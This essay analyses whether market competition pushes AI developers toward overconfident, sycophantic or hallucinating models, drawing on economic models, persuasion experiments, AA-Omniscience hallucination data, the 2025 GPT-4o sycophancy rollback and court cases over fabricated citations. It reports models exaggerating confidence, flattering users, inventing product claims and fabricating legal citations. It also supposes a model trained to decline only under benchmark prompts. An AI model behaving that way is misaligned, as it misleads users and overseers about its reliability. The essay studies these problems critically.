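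Suppose a user expects the answer to a numerical question to be 50, and the model's evidence points to 80. If the evidence deserves half the weight, the honest answer is 65. If the model were as reliable as advertised, its evidence might deserve 80% of the weight, and it would answer 74. More reliable models therefore give answers further from users' expectations on average, so a less reliable model can appear more reliable by exaggerating, in this case by answering 74 instead of 65.

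Checking reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. Users can recognise a less reliable model if its answers stay too close to what they expect, or if checking shows the answers to be too far from the truth. Balancing these risks under Cheng and Reshidi's formula gives a best answer in this example of about 69 if users never check and about 66.4 if they always check, which is still above the honest answer of 65.

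If users mainly check surprising answers, the distortion can reverse. This creates an incentive for answers close to what the user already believes, because they attract less scrutiny. Cheng and Reshidi prove that when the amount of checking rises steeply enough with how surprising an answer is, the company's best policy makes some answers sycophantic, even though agreement itself earns no reward. Under both kinds of checking, some answers misrepresent what the model's evidence supports.

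This model also has only one strategic company. It shows what happens if that company cares about seeming reliable, but it doesn't test whether rivals make the distortion larger.

### Experiments with competing sellers

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) provides direct evidence about rivalry from experiments in which people tried to sell their advice. In one experiment, advisers competed for customers, and in another, each adviser was paired with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, and competition made the overconfidence worse. These results support the first and last steps of the commercial argument, though they come from a small artificial market of people, not companies.

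*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a similar pressure on language models. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose which of two versions they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning texts. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

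They used GPT-4o to look for harmful content before and after training. The table gives the share of texts it flagged, with the second method.

| Content flagged | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
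| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

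Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The widely quoted 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches. Success is also less closely linked to misrepresentation than it appears from the headline figures. With the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, but its sales hardly improved. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

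El and Zou's experiment shows what can happen when sellers compete for people who have little chance to find out that a claim was false. The audience saw only the competing texts, never used the product and never came back as repeat customers. El and Zou didn't measure calibration, however, and an invented product feature is different from an overconfident answer.

### When competition helps users

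Other models reach the opposite conclusion. In Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, providers offer predictions, and each user chooses among the providers whose predictions are right for that user. If two providers use the same model and it is right for 80% of users, each gets 40% of the market. Now suppose one of them switches to a model that is right for only 75% of users, but these include 15% whom its rival gets wrong. Its market share is half its accuracy plus half the share of users for whom it alone is right:

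$$\tfrac{1}{2}(75\% + 15\%) = 45\%.$$

The rival's share also rises, to 50%, and 95% of users now have a provider that is right for them. In the experiments, a few providers and one round of updates were typically enough to serve nearly as many users as possible. But this market leaves out the problem of overconfidence. It assumes users know which providers are right, so a wrong prediction never wins a customer, however confident it sounds.

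Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, allow every provider to have aims that differ from the user's. Their central condition is that the user's interests can be approximated by a weighted combination of the providers' interests:

$$u(a,y) \approx \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c.$$

Here a is the user's action, y is the true state of the world, u is the user's benefit, U_i is provider i's benefit, c is a constant, and the weights w_i are non-negative. Suppose a doctor can consult several medical models, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs. An equal mixture of the models favours every company's drugs by the same amount, so the biases cancel.

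In one version of Collina and colleagues' game, the user tests all the providers and then uses only the most beneficial one. Collina and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, this user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant. If the approximation above is off by at most ε, the user does worse than with that assistant by at most 2ε.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win the user by offering the ideal assistant. If no provider does so, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one it would get by making that offer. But the user's interests are roughly a mixture of the providers' interests, so the current outcome can't be much worse for the user than the ideal one.

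In simulations with up to six providers, adding a second provider often brought a large improvement. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims, and obtains a similar guarantee if providers can tailor their models to each user.

These guarantees may not cover overconfidence. The drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions. But if every developer gains when people rely on AI too much, every mixture contains that bias and the condition fails. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a user who can evaluate the models, use them optimally and draw the right conclusions from their answers.

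### What users would have to know

Competition can still discourage a bias that all developers share if users can tell which developers have it. Suppose the earlier example has two agents, one honest and one that always bluffs. If users can't tell them apart but trust reports of high confidence from either one, they delegate every task to the bluffer and only the easy 30% to the honest agent. If they know which is which, they won't delegate to the bluffer, because its reports are useless and it succeeds on only 48% of tasks.

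| Average fee income per task | Users can't tell them apart | Users know which one bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bluffing agent | 2.0 | 0 |

In the first case, the honest agent earns less than a third as much as its rival and has a strong reason to start bluffing. In the second, the bluffer can get customers only by becoming honest. Fees, abilities and the number of firms are the same in both cases.

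The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether customers can learn which developer's confidence is justified, either before they choose or soon enough afterwards to switch. Cheng and Reshidi's model shows that occasional checks of single answers may not be enough. Customers need something closer to a track record, which compares a language model's confidence with how often it was right.

Even when customers are well informed, competition rewards the more honest assistant only if they want it. The evidence from research on sycophancy is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier findings that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again, and cites a 2025 work that called this a "perverse incentive". Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that more than half of their participants preferred the sycophantic version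 of a chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), however, reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some of them after chatting with an AI. People who used a version instructed to be more sycophantic found it less useful and less enjoyable than those who used the ordinary version, which was already fairly sycophantic. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence was weaker. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

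Users may like flattery only up to a point, and the same could be true of confidence. Competition would then push developers towards the level of confidence users like, which could still be well above the calibrated level.

Some customers can check a model's answers much more easily than others. A programmer whose code fails its tests learns of the mistake within minutes, and a company can try several models on its own past cases before signing a contract. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date may never learn that the answer was wrong. A developer that sells to all of them may therefore gain from calibrated confidence in one market and lose from it in another.

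## What do developers measure, publish and sell?

Developers almost never publish calibration results for new models. The closest public substitute is a test of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The rates differ widely between developers, and within a year some have fallen sharply while others have risen. If the market forced every developer towards confident answers, we probably wouldn't see this pattern. But models are told in the test that declining is better than being wrong, so they may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

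### What model reports leave out

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models or model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. All nine have published results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none has published calibration results. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023, but later releases omitted it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense intend the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

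These reports omit calibration even though it would be technically easy to measure. Most of their tests use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, so each answer is already marked right or wrong, and a tester can ask the model how confident it is.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission of calibration from developers' reports to convention. That explains the omission from the OLMo 3 report better than concealment does, because the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit with much less to lose from a poor score. A commercial motive is still possible for companies, since rivals could use a poor score in their advertising.

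Some developers publish related figures instead. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave error rates on SimpleQA as well as accuracy, so readers could work out how often each model declined to answer. Google's own factuality benchmark includes a "hedging rate", according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These figures are useful, but a model could decline to answer whenever it should and still claim to be certain of every answer it gives.

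The term "hallucination rate" has no standard meaning. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a leaderboard for summarising documents on which Gemini 2.5 Flash has a rate of 3.3%. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (The Decoder) reports a rate of 88% for the same model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall.

### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that the original version had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models answer without search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining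 is better than being wrong.

A second language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, the main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero. This is the penalty of 1 from the earlier section on grading, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

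The hallucination rate is a separate figure:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator to separate a model's tendency to guess from its knowledge. Suppose two models answer every question, and one gets 30% right while the other gets 80% right. Their error rates are 70% and 20%, so the second looks more careful, but both have a hallucination rate of 100% because neither ever declines to answer.

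The rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which got 57% of the questions right. The model therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%). A low rate doesn't make a model reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

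A high rate also does not prove that a model is overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. With a penalty of 1, it should answer them all. It will get about 100 wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate will be 100%. Model C from the first section, which is also perfectly calibrated, would decline its 400 doubtful questions and get 60 of the others wrong, for a rate of 13%. The rate therefore becomes harder to interpret as models learn more of the answers.

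Hedges also don't affect the grade. A reply counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so "I think it was 1987" and "It was 1987" count as the same error if the year is wrong. Selecting difficult questions may make models look more overconfident than they are on everyday questions.

### A year of results

Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark in October 2026 to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the last column of the table shows only roughly how the rates have changed.

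| Developer | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | July to September 2026 | November 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 50% | – | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 64% | Grok 4.20, 17% | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 81% | GPT-5.5, 86% | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus, 48% | Claude Opus 4.7, 36% | Claude Fable 5.1, 73% | Claude Fable 5.2, about 57% |
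| DeepSeek | – | V4 Flash, 96% | V4 Flash (revised), 84% | – |

Most of the figures that circulated during 2026 are accurate. Artificial Analysis itself reported the 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The 28% for GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, is less certain because it comes from a personal blog, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The blog's figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the official ones, but it gives 48% for Claude Fable 5, for which Artificial Analysis later reported 63.6%. The blog may have used an earlier measurement, since Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 an overall score of 40 in June and its September figures imply about 43.

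Voss's figure of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon agrees with the rounded 4% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It is a percentage of the questions the model did not get right, rather than of all questions. Voss mentions that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the total.

For Claude Fable 5.2, the same results page gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Rounding could move the 57% by several points. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol, the cheaper model.

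The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page.

Anthropic's rate rose for much of 2026. Opus 5 reached 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis reported in September that Fable 5.1 went further and attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The extra answers were right about half the time, which is the break-even point, so the overall score stayed level. The change was for the worse for users who lose more from a wrong answer than they gain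 from a right one.

DeepSeek's July 2026 revision of V4 Flash was a clearer improvement. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy stayed at 37% while the hallucination rate fell to 84%, which means about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

### Does the spread fit a common pressure?

Developers' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 96% in spring 2026. If competition forced them all towards the same level of confidence, the rates should be high and close together. Google and xAI both greatly reduced their rates without waiting for an industry standard, even though they offer chatbots to the general public, the market in which the commercial argument most clearly predicts bluffing. Any competitive pressure evidently leaves developers a lot of freedom in how confidently their models answer.

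A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the data. Competition could raise every developer's rate, while differences in training methods and priorities make some rates higher than others. Comparing developers can't rule this out, because all of them compete for users.

The prompt is a larger problem, because a developer could train a model to decline when the instructions say that errors have serious consequences and to answer freely otherwise. That would be commercially ideal, since the model would score well on the benchmark without annoying users in conversation. Moon's experiments with small models showed that abstention can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. A rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience is therefore good evidence that Google can make a model decline, but much weaker evidence that the model does so with ordinary users.

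The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tests chatbots without such a prompt. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of those questions. One of the five criteria was transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one general answer where the rules differ between the UK's four nations.

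In those cases, the chatbots left out caveats that an accurate answer needed. This is closer to what the commercial hypothesis predicts, although a model that doesn't detect that its information is out of date would make the same mistake without commercial pressure.

### Written policies and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that favour expressing uncertainty honestly. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

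The ranking doesn't specify how much worse an error is than no answer, so it doesn't determine how often a model should guess. If the penalty for a confident error is 0.1, a model should answer even at 10% confidence, whereas if the penalty is 9, it should answer only above 90%. Both penalties are consistent with the ranking. GPT-5.5's rate of 86% therefore doesn't strictly violate the policy, although it fits the policy's spirit poorly.

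Anthropic's standard is more specific. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 includes calibration as part of honesty, which means Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The obvious check is to compare Claude's confidence with its accuracy, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such comparison in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card.

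User approval can override a developer's intentions, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In the account it published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

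The episode supports part of the commercial hypothesis. The company trained a widely used product partly on users' immediate approval, which made it worse, and the company's own measurements supported the release. The episode also shows that public criticism can reverse such a change within days. But extravagant flattery is easy to notice and share, whereas a wrong date stated confidently looks just like a right one, so users are much less likely to force a correction of overconfidence.

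### Customers and courts

Business customers have more reason than casual users to care about errors, but the evidence that these customers influence developers is indirect. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* rates models for particular industries, and its finance, legal and healthcare indices all include AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis evidently expects customers in these industries to value factual reliability.

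It also runs a legal benchmark developed with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. A panel of judges checks each document, and one that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A document that omits a required fact also fails, even if it states that the fact couldn't be established, so expressing doubt does little to improve a model's score.

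Voss describes two signs of the harm to professionals. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review after readers found invented academic references and a made-up quotation in it. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of these cases, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings that cited 15 non-existent cases and included eight false quotations.

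Courts usually punish the lawyers in such cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which made the problem famous, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's false statement about refunds. Decisions like these affect a model's developer only if its customers become more demanding or leave. The growing number of cases suggests that many lawyers still don't check what they file, although wider use of AI and better tracking would also raise the count.

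Direct liability would put more pressure on developers. According to Voss, the Regional Court of Munich ruled in May 2026 that Google was directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI-generated search summaries, because the summaries were Google's "own statement" and not search results. It is unclear whether courts elsewhere will follow.

An American court had reached a different result a year earlier. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in Georgia ruled against a radio host who had sued after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Such a warning is easy to give, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. If courts accept it as a defence, developers have little legal reason to offer anything more informative.

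Like a benchmark that penalises errors, the Munich approach raises the confidence a model needs before answering is worth the risk, and so encourages it to abstain. It does much less to encourage a model to say "70%" when it has a 70% chance of being right, because a false statement may still lead to a lawsuit even if it is hedged.

### Changing what leaderboards reward

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that the major leaderboards add a column for it. They also propose that reviewers of research papers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw, much like missing training settings. These proposals are compatible with the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues, which would change the main score itself.

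Leaderboards have adopted parts of this agenda. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of its benchmark, criticizes grading without penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do. The company has since added the hallucination rate to its Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers and journalists often use to rank models. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 8% of the Index in June 2026, and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) counted for 4%. The weights are now 10% and 5%.

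Because accuracy counts for twice as much, guessing might still seem to pay. Whether it does depends on the model's other answers. If c and i are now the shares of right and wrong answers, the two parts together contribute

$$10\,c + 5\left(1-\frac{i}{1-c}\right)$$

points to the Index. Take a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, which earns it 7.5 points. If it attempts one more question, a right answer adds about 0.05 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.10. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 67% chance of being right, so the Index asks this model for more caution than the benchmark's own net score does.

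The formula works less well for the most accurate models. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, roughly like Claude Fable 5.2. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, so its score under the formula falls by about 0.04 points. The hallucination rate rises because the question leaves the denominator while the number of errors stays the same. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since a right answer always adds a point.

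Of two equally accurate models, the Index gives five points more to one that declines every question it can't answer correctly than to one that answers all of those questions wrongly. This is a substantial difference, equal to GPT-6.2 Astra's whole gain over GPT-6 Astra. Developers who want to lead the ranking therefore now have a reason to teach their models to decline, at least under the benchmark's instructions.

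Adding a calibration column would take little extra work. Humanity's Last Exam has reported calibration error since before these proposals, and the Intelligence Index includes HLE-Diamond, a revised version with 1,000 questions. The official prompt asks the model to state its confidence in each answer. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt and grades every answer, so it collects the confidence and correctness data needed to measure calibration, but the HLE-Diamond scores it describes count only correct answers.
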